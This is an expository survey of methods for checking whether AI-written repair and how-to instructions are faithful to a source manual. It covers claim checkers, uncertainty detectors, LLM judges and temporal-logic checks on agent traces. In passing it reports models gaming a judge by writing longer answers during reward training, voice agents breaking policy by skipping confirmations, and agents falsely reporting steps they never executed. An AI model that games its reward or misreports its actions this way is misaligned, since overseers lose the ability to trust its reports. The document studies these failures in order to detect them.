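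These rows still used the audited reference graphs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model also writes the reference. The researchers did most of the auditing themselves. A second pass over two of the ten procedures produced four notes about granularity but no disagreement that would change a required path. Each faulty case also contained exactly one failure in a clean synthetic record, whereas Answer B has two failures, and the matcher can detect only one of them.

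## Checking the content of each step against the source document

Step matching accepts Answer B's 13 A fuse as a match for step 3 of the pump manual, so a scorer also has to check the details of each matched step. Step 3 contains an action (fit), an object (a fuse), a quantity (10 A) and a condition (the old fuse is blown). Other steps may include a tool, a warning or a prohibition.

### Splitting, retrieving and labelling

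The standard method has three stages.

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each stating one thing.
2. A search program finds the passages in the source document that bear on each claim.
3. A second model compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

The second model may be an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Early detectors relied heavily on such models because there was little human-labelled data for training anything more specialized, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). These detectors often judged a whole summary at once, and splitting summaries into claims came later. A general language model can also do the labelling. *CLATTER* (2025) has the model break a text into claims before it judges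 whether the source entails them.

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) compares AI-written scientific papers with the human originals. It labels a reasonable detail "neutral" if the original doesn't mention it, since an unmentioned detail isn't necessarily contradicted. It rates contradictions as major (a wrong number, for instance) or minor (loose wording), and a coding agent then rechecks each one to reduce false alarms. The neutral label is too lenient for a repair manual, because an invented step such as "Drain the pump housing" would count as neutral. A scorer for procedures can accept unmentioned explanations, such as "a jammed motor can blow a fuse", but should count unmentioned instructions as errors.

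The choice of document matters as much as the labels. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness by the retrieved text alone, excluding anything the model learned in training. In its example, a customer asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support, and the answer varies by plan and over time. Fuse ratings also vary by pump. If the search returns the manual for a larger pump that takes a 13 A fuse, the checker will mark Answer B's fuse as supported. The paper's method links each suspicious phrase to the passage it was checked against, so a technician could notice that the passage came from the wrong manual.

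### Restating instructions as claims

FActScore, the method that made claim splitting popular, was built for biographies, where a sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" is already a claim. A troubleshooting step such as "Fit a 10 A fuse" is a command, so it is neither true nor false. The checker first has to restate it as a claim, such as "when the fuse is blown, the manual says to fit a 10 A fuse".

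Splitting a sentence into separate claims often removes its conditions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medical advice in which a patient is told that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore's method, run with GPT-4o-mini, split this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and the doctors may recommend a specialist. The first two claims present parts of the condition as fact, and the third omits the condition.

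The same fault would make a check of the pump instructions unreliable. The sentence "if the fuse is intact, tighten the motor cable" is faithful to the manual, but splitting it in this way gives "the fuse is intact" and "tighten the motor cable". For a user with a blown fuse, the first claim is false and the second looks like the wrong branch of the procedure.

MedScore changes the splitting stage to avoid this. Its prompt includes the text around each sentence, so that the model can replace "this situation" with the situation in question. The prompt also contains eight worked examples and instructions to turn commands into statements, keep conditions attached, and leave out sympathy and small talk. Huang and colleagues tested MedScore on two sets of answers to patients' questions. One set consisted of verified doctors' replies on a Reddit forum, which a language model had expanded with explanations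 and kind words. The other consisted of answers from members of the public on Yahoo! Answers.

FActScore produced the most claims, but most of those in a small hand-checked sample were unusable. VeriScore, a later method that keeps only claims classed as verifiable, produced mostly sound claims but discarded much of the advice and extracted no claims from some answers. MedScore extracted more valid claims than either. The final score for the same answers also varied significantly with the splitting method, the reference texts and the model that did the labelling, so support rates are comparable only if they come from the same pipeline.

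A step can restate an instruction without being precise. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026) examined how clinical experts verify medical claims from social media against trial evidence, and found that many claims were too underspecified to settle and that the verdicts were inherently subjective. Checking steps against a manual is easier because the manual is one fixed text, but vague wording is still a problem. If the manual gives a torque for the cable terminal and the answer says "tighten it firmly", people could reasonably disagree about whether the step matches the manual.

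### Checking the 13 A fuse

Answer B's five steps become five claims. For the third, "when the fuse is blown, the manual says to fit a 13 A fuse", the search should return step 3 of the manual, and the label should be "contradicted". This label depends on the assumption that the holder takes one fuse with one rating. Without it, an entailment model might output "not mentioned". The other four claims are supported, so Answer B's claim support rate is 4/5, or 80%, compared with 100% for Answer A.

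A much simpler program could find the same error by extracting every number and its unit from each matched pair of steps and flagging any difference. It needs no language model and gives the same result every time, but it detects only differences in quantities.

| Instruction in the answer | Rule for numbers and units | Correct label for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a 13 A fuse. | Flags it | Contradicted |
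| Fit a 10,000 mA fuse. | Passes it only if the program converts units | Supported |
| Never fit a 10 A fuse. | Passes it | Contradicted |
| Fit a 10 A fuse even if the old one is intact. | Passes it | Contradicted |
| Fit a new fuse. | Flags it only if every number in the manual's step must appear | Supported |

The last instruction omits the rating, and the claim check does not detect omissions. A scorer therefore also needs a reverse check, which tests whether the answer states each detail of the manual's step. This also finds missing tools and warnings.

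The number rule should compare the answer only with the matching step. If it searches the whole manual, a 13 A fuse mentioned for another model will make the error look supported. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper from the software company FlowX, checks extracted values by exact matching, approximate matching and arithmetic. Approximate matching is useful for misspelled names but dangerous for quantities, because "fit a 10 A fuse" and "fit a 13 A fuse" have 14 of their 15 characters in common. Quantities need an exact comparison after unit conversion, with a tolerance only where the manual allows one.

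Even a correct check can produce a misleading percentage when the text is short. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) reports that evidence supported 66.9% of claims on a set of short factual questions, compared with 78.8–86.4% on four other benchmarks. The paper attributes the gap to small differences in units or in the date of the data, which have a large effect on the percentage when an answer has only two or three claims. Repair steps are just as short, so listing quantity errors separately is safer than including them only in an average.

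More elaborate detectors can also miss an unsupported step if it closely imitates the manual's wording. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds a graph that connects each claim to the retrieved passages, and scores an answer by how well its claims connect. One answer from Llama-2-13B added an unsupported procedural claim but still scored a perfect 1.00, because its phrasing closely matched the passages. This is one example from a weak model, but Answer B's fuse instruction copies its manual just as closely.

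Published results for content checking vary widely. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* described the detectors of early 2025 as only modestly effective on general benchmarks. In medicine, *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) reports that a system called CHECK reduced the hallucination rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 31% to 0.3% on 1,500 questions about 100 major clinical trials. Its classifier reached an AUC of 0.95–0.96 on medical benchmarks, meaning it ranked a random faulty answer above a random sound one about 95% of the time. Exact figures matter in both trial reports and manuals, but someone can check an answer about a trial by itself, while checking a repair step also requires knowing which branch of the procedure the user is on.

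### Detectors that do not consult the document

Some detectors never compare the answer with a source. One group asks the model the same question many times and measures how much the answers disagree. The program groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If six of ten answers specify a 10 A fuse and four specify a 13 A fuse, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. If all ten agree, it is 0.

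*HEDGE* (2025) applies this idea to questions about medical images, distorting the images as well as resampling the answers. It groups the answers using either an entailment model or embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those Sentence-BERT produces. It detected hallucinations best in Qwen2.5-VL and worst in Med-Gemma. Embeddings often separated good answers from bad ones more clearly, but entailment worked better for sentence-length answers. Entailment seems the better choice for repair steps, because they are usually full sentences and embeddings may place "10 A" and "13 A" very close together.

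Another group of detectors uses data from inside the model. The simplest use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, on the theory that it assigns lower ones when it is guessing. Others use its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes. RAGLens, the detector in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), converts the activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and uses these features to predict whether the text is unsupported. People who can use a model only through a company's interface usually can't see its activations.

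Now suppose that most pumps in a model's training data take a 13 A fuse, but this pump takes a different one. The model answers "13 A" every time with high probability, so the entropy is 0. These detectors measure uncertainty, so they miss the error. The model may be right about pumps in general, and only the local manual shows that it is wrong about this one.

An activation-based detector is more likely to work if it has learned to recognize when a model is ignoring the document it was given. *LatentAudit* (2026) tests its internal-signal detector on four versions of each of 400 faithful examples per dataset. One version replaces the evidence with text on a similar topic from the wrong source, much like giving the model the manual for a neighbouring pump. However, the researchers created these failures deliberately, and how well a detector catches planted errors is a poor guide to how well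 it catches natural ones. The main test questions also came from biomedical abstracts, Wikipedia and trivia, where general knowledge helps a model more than it does with one manufacturer's fuse ratings.

Asking another model to judge the answer from memory has the same weakness. In *MEDHALU*, by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, evaluators were given no source document and looked for errors that GPT-3.5 had put into answers to health questions. GPT-4 had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for faulty and clean answers) of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for people without medical training and 0.70 for medical experts. The experts said they cross-checked answers against references such as UpToDate and the NHS website. Current models know far more medicine than GPT-4, but a model can't work out from general knowledge which fuse a particular manufacturer chose.

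### Whether the model used the document

Comparing the claim with the manual catches the error when a model says the fuse is 13 A and the manual says 10 A. But if the model correctly says 10 A, the comparison can't show whether it read the manual or remembered the rating. If the manufacturer later changes the rating in the manual, a model relying on memory may still say 10 A.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) distinguishes supported answers from lucky guesses by giving a model prompts that fit two hidden situations equally well, so the same unsupported answer is right in one and wrong in the other. In 64 cases that required evidence, a control program made the model look up the missing facts whenever it was about to answer without support, which happened 21 times. Ten of those answers were wrong, and the model corrected all of them. The other eleven were already right, so an accuracy score would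 have counted them as successes.

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure a document's influence on dialogue replies in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*. They calculated log [P(r | d, h) ÷ P(r | h)], where r is the reply, d the document and h the conversation so far. The score is high if the document makes the reply much more probable. If a model gives "fit a 13 A fuse" a probability of 0.8 with or without the manual, the score is log 1, or 0. A correct "10 A" would also score 0 if the manual did not change its probability, so the score measures influence more directly than agreement with the document. On BEGIN, a benchmark of replies from older dialogue systems, the measure identified faithful replies with an F1 of 0.697, against 0.610 for the best earlier metric.

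The Hallucination Dependence Index asks a similar question about a model's whole output. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, run the same prompts with and without the evidence and measure how much of the hallucination the evidence removes:

index = (hallucination without evidence − hallucination with evidence) ÷ hallucination without evidence

Suppose two repair assistants each make unsupported claims 10% of the time with the manual. Without it, one does so 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both have a support rate of 90% with the manual, but their indices are (80 − 10) ÷ 80 = 0.875 and (20 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0.50, because the manual reduces the first assistant's rate of unsupported claims by a larger proportion.

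Gonehal and colleagues tested four models on summaries of 119 lung-cancer cases, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. With the evidence, the models' support rates were fairly similar, from 81.9% for a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash to 93.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their indices ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. Without the evidence, Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64.8%. Ranking the models' safety by the index reverses the order given by support rates alone.

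The reversed ranking is not obviously the right one. A clinic that always supplies the evidence would still get more unsupported claims from Gemini 3 Flash, and a model can get a high index partly by doing badly without evidence. A low index may mean either that the model makes the same claims with or without evidence, or that it declines to answer without evidence and so has few hallucinations to remove. To distinguish these cases, the researchers measured how much the model's two outputs overlapped in meaning. GPT-5.4-mini had a low index but an overlap of only 3.2%, which they took as a sign of appropriate refusal. For a repair assistant, the index is most useful alongside the support rate, as a warning about what may happen when the manual changes.

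Checkers can also label steps without using the document. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) describes a test that replaces or removes the evidence but keeps the examples the same. A checker passes if its AUC is lower in both conditions than with the original evidence. This is easy to pass, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.94 would be enough. A stricter test for the pump would change "10 A" to "6 A" in the checker's copy of the manual and see whether its label for "fit a 10 A fuse" changes from supported to contradicted.

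### Combining several measures

Each measure misses something, so combining them may work better. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) combines language-model judges with measures of word overlap, similarity of meaning, exact matches and agreement between graphs of extracted facts. It uses human ratings of faithfulness, 100 for each kind of task, to train a tree-based model that weights the measures. The table shows how closely the best single measure and the combination correlated with those ratings.

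| Task | Best single measure | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Questions with long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.578 | 0.581 |

Only the gain for long answers is large. The combined figures come from held-out examples, while the single-measure figures match those reported for the full set, so the smallest gains may not be real. Malin and colleagues argue that combining helps because language-model judges tend to be too lenient and matching measures tend to be too strict. None of the four tasks involved following a procedure.

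A weighted combination can also hide a dangerous detail. Answer B's fuse instruction would score well on word overlap and similarity of meaning, and this could outweigh a failed number check. For repairs, the lowest score is often the one that matters. Among the single measures for dialogue summaries, scoring a summary by its least faithful point did almost as well as averaging all the points (correlations of 0.573 and 0.578).

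*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a harmonic mean for this reason. It combines three scores between 0 and 1, for use of the document (U), stability (S) and consistency (C):

index = 3 ÷ (1/U + 1/S + 1/C)

Suppose the model that always says "13 A" scores 0.9 for stability and 0.9 for consistency, but only 0.1 for its use of the manual. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.63, and their harmonic mean is 0.25. The harmonic mean is this low only if use of the manual is measured correctly, and a model that reads the manual but misreads the rating could still score well on all three. An exact check of the fuse rating would catch that error, provided that failing the check rejects the step regardless of the other scores.

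## Judging written instructions with a language model

Comparing an answer with a manual works when that one document determines what the answer should contain. Many people who ask for instructions don't have a particular document in mind. There may be several sound ways to fix a broken pump, with different steps and tools, and a program that compares every answer with one manual will mark most of them down. A team can list the acceptable methods for one pump, but not for thousands of household tasks.

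Matching also doesn't separate important differences from harmless ones. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In one, the user decorates a terracotta pot as a gift, and a gift message that differs from the reference is harmless. In the other, the seller of a share in a jointly owned apartment must give the co-owners 30 days to respond, but one model's fluent five-step answer left out the wait. A matching program could penalize both differences equally. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, can weigh them differently, though its verdicts are less predictable than a program's.

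### From web pages to a yes-or-no score

Chang and colleagues wanted to score how-to instructions on many subjects. They started with 980,000 web pages, covering 14 topics, that a classifier had labelled as tutorials. They processed these pages in five stages, using GPT-4.1 for every step that needed a language model.

1. The model extracts a goal and an ordered list of steps, if the page contains one.
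2. A simple program discards lists with fewer than five steps or more than fifteen, and lists that repeat themselves.
3. The model removes unsuitable procedures, such as those tied to a named product, those that consist of clicking through software, and those whose order doesn't matter.
4. The model rewrites the goal and steps until only one sequence fits, and lists the tools and materials that the steps mention.
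5. The model checks the result and removes anything still invalid.

This produced 351,162 procedures and cost $5,717. The researchers set aside 7,000, 500 per topic, as a test set called How2Bench. GPT-4.1 judged that 96.6% of these 7,000 procedures would reasonably achieve their goals, but this is a weak check because the same model had already filtered them.

The filtering makes the procedures easier to judge but less like a repair manual. It would probably remove the pump manual for naming a product. If the manual stayed in, the rewriting prompt would have the model pick one branch of each "if X, do Y" step, so the instructions for either the fuse or the motor cable would be lost. The same prompt turns prohibitions into positive actions or deletes them, which could remove a rule against working with wet hands. How2Bench therefore tests whether instructions would achieve a goal, not whether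 a model follows the branches and prohibitions of a particular document.

The tested model receives the goal, the tools and materials, and the required number of steps, and writes one sentence per step. In the scoring method, How2Score, a judge then compares the answer with the reference and looks for critical failures. A critical failure is any deviation serious enough to prevent the goal from being reached or make the instructions unusable, such as an omission, an extra action, a contradiction or severe vagueness. The judge's prompt includes examples. Soaking lentils for 30 minutes instead of eight hours is a critical failure. Meditating with feet flat on the floor instead of cross-legged is acceptable, as is leaving out an action that another step implies.

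The judge explains its reasoning and lists every critical failure it finds, with the numbers of the steps involved. An answer passes if the list is empty and fails otherwise, so one failure counts as much as four:

score = answers with no critical failure ÷ all answers judged

This definition works poorly for the pump, because Answer A's missing lock-off doesn't prevent the goal from being met if the stated goal is a running pump. A judge might still object, since Chang and colleagues list unsafe actions among the failures they observed. It would be safer to write the requirement into the goal, as in "get the pump running without touching a live circuit".

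The definition also counts declining to help as a failure. When GPT-5 refused to give step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure that copies DNA and offered an overview instead, the judge marked the response as a failure. That is reasonable in a test of instruction writing, but a support assistant whose manual requires it to stop and call a technician needs a different rule.

### How far people and judges agree

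A judge can't reliably separate critical failures from other differences from the reference if that distinction is unclear, so Chang and colleagues first measured whether people could make it. In pilot studies with 300 annotations, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.273). Many annotators either treated every difference from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the text read smoothly.

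The researchers then rewrote the training, adding more examples near the boundary. The final version explained five critical failures and six acceptable variations. They gave candidates a short qualification test and kept the three who best understood the task. These three labelled 200 answers, and alpha for the pass-or-fail verdict rose to 0.593. Alpha for where the first failure occurred was only 0.307.

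Some of this improvement must come from how the annotators were selected, since three people who passed a test on the researchers' definition should agree more than three typical users would. The 200 answers also excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, so the study doesn't show how well electricians would agree about instructions for a pump. The low figure for location may arise because annotators can place the same failure at different steps. If an answer leaves out the step of locking the power off, one annotator may mark the missing step and another the inspection that the omission makes dangerous.

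GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the three annotators on 83.0% of the answers, the highest rate among five large models; the lowest was 76.5%. Chang and colleagues wanted a cheap judge that other researchers could run without depending on a company's interface, so they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts and named it How2Judge. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, with the same definition of a critical failure, procedures from the website wikiHow and its own small judge, StepEval. Its three annotators reached an alpha of 0.612.

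| Judge | Study | Agreement with human majority | Where the majority found a failure | Where it found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chang and colleagues | 83.0% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| How2Judge | Chang and colleagues | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5 | Rahmani and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| StepEval | Rahmani and colleagues | 82.5% | 80.2% | 84.8% |

For comparison, each human annotator agreed with the other two on 84.7–88.5% of the answers in Chang and colleagues' study and 87.2–90.5% in the wikiHow study. The wikiHow range leaves out answers on which the other two disagreed. Those are likely to be the hardest, so the gap between people and judges there is probably smaller than it looks. Each study used only 200 answers, so chance could move any judge's figure by about five points in either direction.

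How2Judge passed about a fifth of the answers in which the majority found a failure, and flagged nearly a fifth of those in which the majority found none. The judges that Singh and colleagues tested on planted failures missed many omissions but rarely raised false alarms. Anyone reporting a failure rate from such verdicts should correct it for missed failures and false alarms.

One of Chang and colleagues' examples shows that the small judge, How2Judge, can be inconsistent. The reference for the DNA procedure gives exact temperatures, times and numbers of cycles, but neither Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer nor Claude Opus 4.5's gave any temperatures. How2Judge failed Gemini's instruction to run a program "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair" for vagueness, but passed Claude's instruction to run the program "with appropriate cycling conditions".

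Pass rates also depend heavily on which model is the judge. For the same set of answers from Qwen3-4B, How2Judge gave a pass rate of 30.3%, GPT-5 gave 27.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 15.7%. Rankings were more stable, as judges from three companies all ranked those companies' leading models in the same order. A pass rate is therefore useful for comparing models under one judge, but it is weak evidence of how often instructions would fail in practice.

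### Using the score as a training reward

Training a model to raise a measure is a harder test of that measure. Chang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to three small open models, using 100,000 of the mined procedures. Each model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-reward answers more likely. The reward combined How2Judge's verdict with a check on step numbering and a score for length. The table gives pass rates under How2Judge, followed by the gain when GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers instead.

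| Model | Before | After | Gain | Gain under GPT-5 | Gain under Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 13.2 points | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 10.1 points | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3% | 37.9% | 10.6 points | 11.1 | 6.8 |

The Gemini column is the more independent check, because How2Judge was trained on GPT-5's verdicts. The gains there are smaller, so the models probably learned some habits that raise How2Judge's scores in particular, but most of the improvement remains. Scores on twelve other benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, showed no consistent decline.

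The length score was essential because the researchers found in early experiments that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score, even when they tried to add no information. They therefore limited each step to one concise sentence in the test prompt, but some of the bias remained. Across seven models, an answer longer by 10% of the reference's length had about 16% higher odds of passing.

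During training, the length score gave full credit only to answers within 20% of the reference's length. In preliminary runs without it, Qwen3-8B's answers grew to 1.53 times the length of the reference, and its pass rate reached 67.0% instead of 48.6%, close to GPT-5's 68.0% under the same judge. Chang and colleagues attribute the jump to length gaming. Some of the extra words may have supplied missing times and quantities, which would be a real improvement, but it is hard to believe that a model of this size nearly caught up with GPT-5 by writing about 50% more. Step recall is less exposed to this problem because added explanation, such as a paragraph on why fuses blow, may raise a judge's score but doesn't match any step in the manual.

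The researchers also found that training instruction-tuned models to imitate the reference text lowered their pass rates by between 1 and 8 points. They suggest that imitating one wording is a different skill from avoiding critical failures. That seems right, but the largest drop came from an Olmo model whose answers also became 27% shorter, so the judge's bias toward longer answers may explain part of that drop.

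### Finding a wrong step or restoring the order

Rahmani and colleagues tested more directly whether models can recognize a faulty procedure. They took 6,885 wikiHow procedures and replaced one step in each with a step from another procedure in the same category. The model was given the goal and the altered list, without the original, and had to identify the wrong step. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 71.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%, and the smallest open models scored about 50%.

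The models were told that exactly one step was wrong. A judge must first decide whether anything is wrong, which is harder, although a How2Score judge has a reference to compare against. The position of the fault may also matter. Gemini 3 Flash found 77.0% of the wrong steps that came last but only 64.9% of those that came first. The two groups contain different procedures, so position may not be the cause, but the pattern is worrying for repairs because steps such as locking the power off tend to come first.

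A model can write instructions well and still check them poorly. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote complete procedures for the same goals, StepEval passed 92.1% of them, but the model missed a third of the planted wrong steps when checking instructions. The writing prompt set no length limit, so the 92.1% may be somewhat high.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the correct steps and had the models restore the order. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an exact match for 63.0% of procedures. Its accuracy fell from 86.8% on procedures with two steps to 33.1% on those with nine or more. Exact matching penalizes any change in order, even though some steps can be swapped without harm. A partial-credit score, based on how many edits separate the two orders, fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. The references are also imperfect. In a sample of 200, 81.5% were accepted by a majority of human checkers.

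Even so, an order score based on the procedure's graph is a safer check on a long repair than a judge's general knowledge. The wrong-step test is still useful for choosing a judge, because a team can plant wrong steps in its own manuals and count how many each candidate finds, without paying anyone to label the answers.

### Penalizing a skipped confirmation

How2Score focuses on whether instructions would achieve the goal, but a judge can also check the steps an assistant took. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 213 simulated calls about airline bookings, healthcare staffing and IT support. A program scores task completion by comparing the database's final state with the expected one. Separately, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the agent's instructions, its tools and the record of the call, and judges the agent's faithfulness on five types of failure.

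| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Made-up tool input | The agent looks up a booking code that neither the caller nor a tool supplied. |
| Misreported tool result | The agent says a flight is on time when the tool shows a delay. |
| Broken policy | The agent cancels a booking before getting the confirmation that the policy requires. |
| Unresolved ambiguity | The caller gives two different dates, and the agent picks one without asking. |
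| Other invention | The agent states something that has no source and fits none of the types above. |

The judge gives each of the five types a 3 for no issue, a 2 for a minor or ambiguous issue, or a 1 for a clear violation with material impact. The call's overall rating is the lowest of the five. An agent that cancels a booking without the required confirmation but does everything else perfectly therefore gets a 1, although its average rating would be 2.6.

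This holds even if the caller wanted the cancellation and the database ends up correct. Under the prompt, telling the caller afterwards does not satisfy a requirement to ask beforehand. A skipped confirmation is like Answer A's missing lock-off in this respect. The judge also may not invent rules. If the policy doesn't require explicit confirmation, a caller who clearly asks for an action and supplies the details has given enough consent.

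The two measures rank systems differently. Among the 12 systems, GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the highest average score for task completion (0.739 out of 1) but only 0.360 for faithfulness. A system built on GPT-5.4 scored lower on task completion (0.609) but highest on faithfulness (0.754). Across all systems, the judge found at least one broken policy in 61% of calls. Such rates can be misleadingly low, because an agent that stalls early has fewer chances to break a policy. One system's rate rose from 48% to 63% when the researchers counted only the calls it finished.

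To validate the judge, two linguists rated each of 63 calls not used in writing the prompt. The judge's agreement with the linguists, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.836, compared with 0.740 between the two linguists. But the linguists saw the verdicts of three candidate judges, without the models' names, before giving their own. Bogavelli and colleagues allowed this because people had trouble finding subtle failures in long records unaided. Seeing the verdicts probably raised the agreement, since a linguist is more likely to accept a failure that a judge has flagged and to overlook one that none has.

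Accuracy also varied by model. On the 137 calls used to develop the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right faithfulness rating 83.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was better at judging whether the agent moved the conversation forward efficiently.

### Choices in designing the prompt

A yes-or-no verdict suits decisions such as whether to release a repair assistant, and people agree on it more than on where a failure occurred. A graded scale separates a clumsy phrase from a dangerous omission, but someone has to choose the pass mark. Bogavelli and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a pass, which gives a pass rate of 56.4%, but requiring a 3 would lower it to 24.4%. Reporting how many calls received each rating shows how this choice affects the result. The prompt should assign the lowest grade to any response that omits a step that protects the user, so that a missing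 lock-off isn't graded as minor.

A How2Score judge looks for failures of any kind, and a single failure may belong to several categories. This works well enough for an overall verdict but poorly for counting omissions separately from wrong quantities. Bogavelli and colleagues define five failure types so that each problem belongs to exactly one, and they list what counts as each type and what doesn't. Their judge still handles all five in one prompt. A repair team could ask a separate question about each active step, such as "Does the answer tell the user to lock the power off before touching the fuse?" This takes more computation, but it makes the judge compare the answer with the procedure step by step.

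Rahmani and colleagues evaluate a single step by substituting it for the original step in the reference procedure and having the judge read the whole procedure. The other steps are unchanged, so any real failure must come from the new one. The judge can also detect when the step repeats an earlier one or conflicts with a later one, which it couldn't do by comparing two isolated sentences.

A judge needs to see the manual to know that a particular pump takes a 10 A fuse. The How2Score prompt also describes the reference as guaranteed to work and instructs the judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible. This keeps the judge from substituting its own idea of a good repair, but it makes the judge treat a misprint in the manual as correct.

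A judge that sees the reference may also flag every difference, as some of the pilot annotators did, so the prompt has to specify which details must match. In one wikiHow procedure, the user runs "uptime -p" to check how long a Linux computer has been running. StepEval accepted plain "uptime", which gives the same information in another format. That is sensible for a home user, but it would be wrong in a company procedure whose next step passes the output to a program that expects the "uptime -p" format.

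A second judge without access to the manual could flag steps that seem dangerous regardless of what the manual prescribes, including steps misprinted in the manual. Flagged steps would be worth a technician's review, but the absence of a flag would be weak evidence of safety, because the best model in the wrong-step test missed more than a quarter of the planted steps.

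## Comparing the steps a model reports with the steps it carried out

When a model gives written instructions, the user carries out the steps, so the evaluator judges the text. An agent that can operate software or equipment carries out the steps itself, and its final message may not match what it did. The model generates "I have locked the power off" by predicting likely text from its context, and at the end of a pump repair that sentence is likely whether or not the agent sent the command.

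A trace can show whether a model carried out a step it reported, because the software that runs the tools, not the model, writes the trace. If the model reports using the power switch but the trace contains no call to it, the report is false.

A false completion report is a statement that a step or task is complete when the trace contains no successful execution of it. A scorer has to check each tool call's result as well as the call itself. In the chiller run of Badave and colleagues, the agent called the anomaly detector but got an empty result, so a scorer that looked only for the call would have passed the run. Checking the result still has a limit, because the trace shows only what the tool returned. If the power switch returns "locked" while its relay is stuck, the agent's report will match the trace, but both will be wrong.

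An agent can also give the right answer without running the required checks. *AgentLTL* illustrates this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code repository. One run searches the repository and reads the relevant file, while the other makes no tool calls and gives the same correct answer from memory. The second run may contain no false statement, since the agent never claimed to have checked the repository.

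### Writing the requirements as rules

Suppose a maintenance robot repairs the pump, and each step in the manual is a tool that it can call. A scorer can then write the procedure as rules about the order of calls. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, has four operators that are useful here:

- G p: p holds at every position from now on.
- F p: p holds at some position from now on.
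- p U q: p holds until q does, and q must eventually hold.
- p W q: p holds until q does, but if q never holds, p must hold to the end.

With ¬ for "not", "lock off before inspecting" becomes

¬inspect W lock

The robot may not inspect the fuse until it has locked the power off, and if it never locks the power, it may never inspect. "Every restart is preceded by an unlock" has the same form:

¬restart W unlock

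A robot that stops early and calls a technician satisfies both rules. If the rules used U instead of W, the robot would violate them by never locking or unlocking the power.

The restart rule has a gap, however. If the robot locks, unlocks and restarts, then locks again for a second look and restarts with the power still locked, it passes, because an unlock did come earlier. A stricter rule covers repeats:

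G(lock → (¬restart W unlock))

After every lock, the robot may not restart until the next unlock. Answer A satisfies this rule because it never locks the power, so a scorer needs both versions of the rule.

Small differences in how software defines terms can change what a rule detects. *AgentLTL* has a built-in predicate, Before(lock, inspect), that compares the first occurrence of each call and fails if either is missing, so it treats an omission as an ordering error and ignores repeated calls. The framework also formally defines its basic "called" predicate over the whole trace rather than at one position. The first rule, if written with that predicate, would pass any trace that contains a lock-off, even one that came after the inspection. The formulas above need custom predicates that check only the current call, which the framework allows.

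A broken rule identifies the requirement that the agent violated, whereas several equally good alignments may disagree about which step was wrong.

### A weighted compliance score

*AgentLTL* gives each rule a weight and calculates

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

It sorts the rules into six layers. The table gives one pump rule for each layer and shows what happens if the robot, with the manual in its prompt, carries out Answer A (inspect, fit a 10 A fuse, restart) or Answer B (inspect, lock, fit a 13 A fuse, unlock, restart).

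| Layer | Rule for the pump | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | Replace the fuse and leave the cable alone. | 2.0 | Pass | Pass |
| Inputs stated in the prompt | Specify a 10 A fuse. | 1.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Full sequence | Make all five calls in order. | 4.0 | Fail | Fail |
| Order of pairs | Lock before inspecting. | 3.0 | Fail | Fail |
| Number of calls | Lock exactly once. | 3.0 | Fail | Pass |
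| Exact inputs | Match every input of the fuse call. | 1.0 | Pass | Fail |

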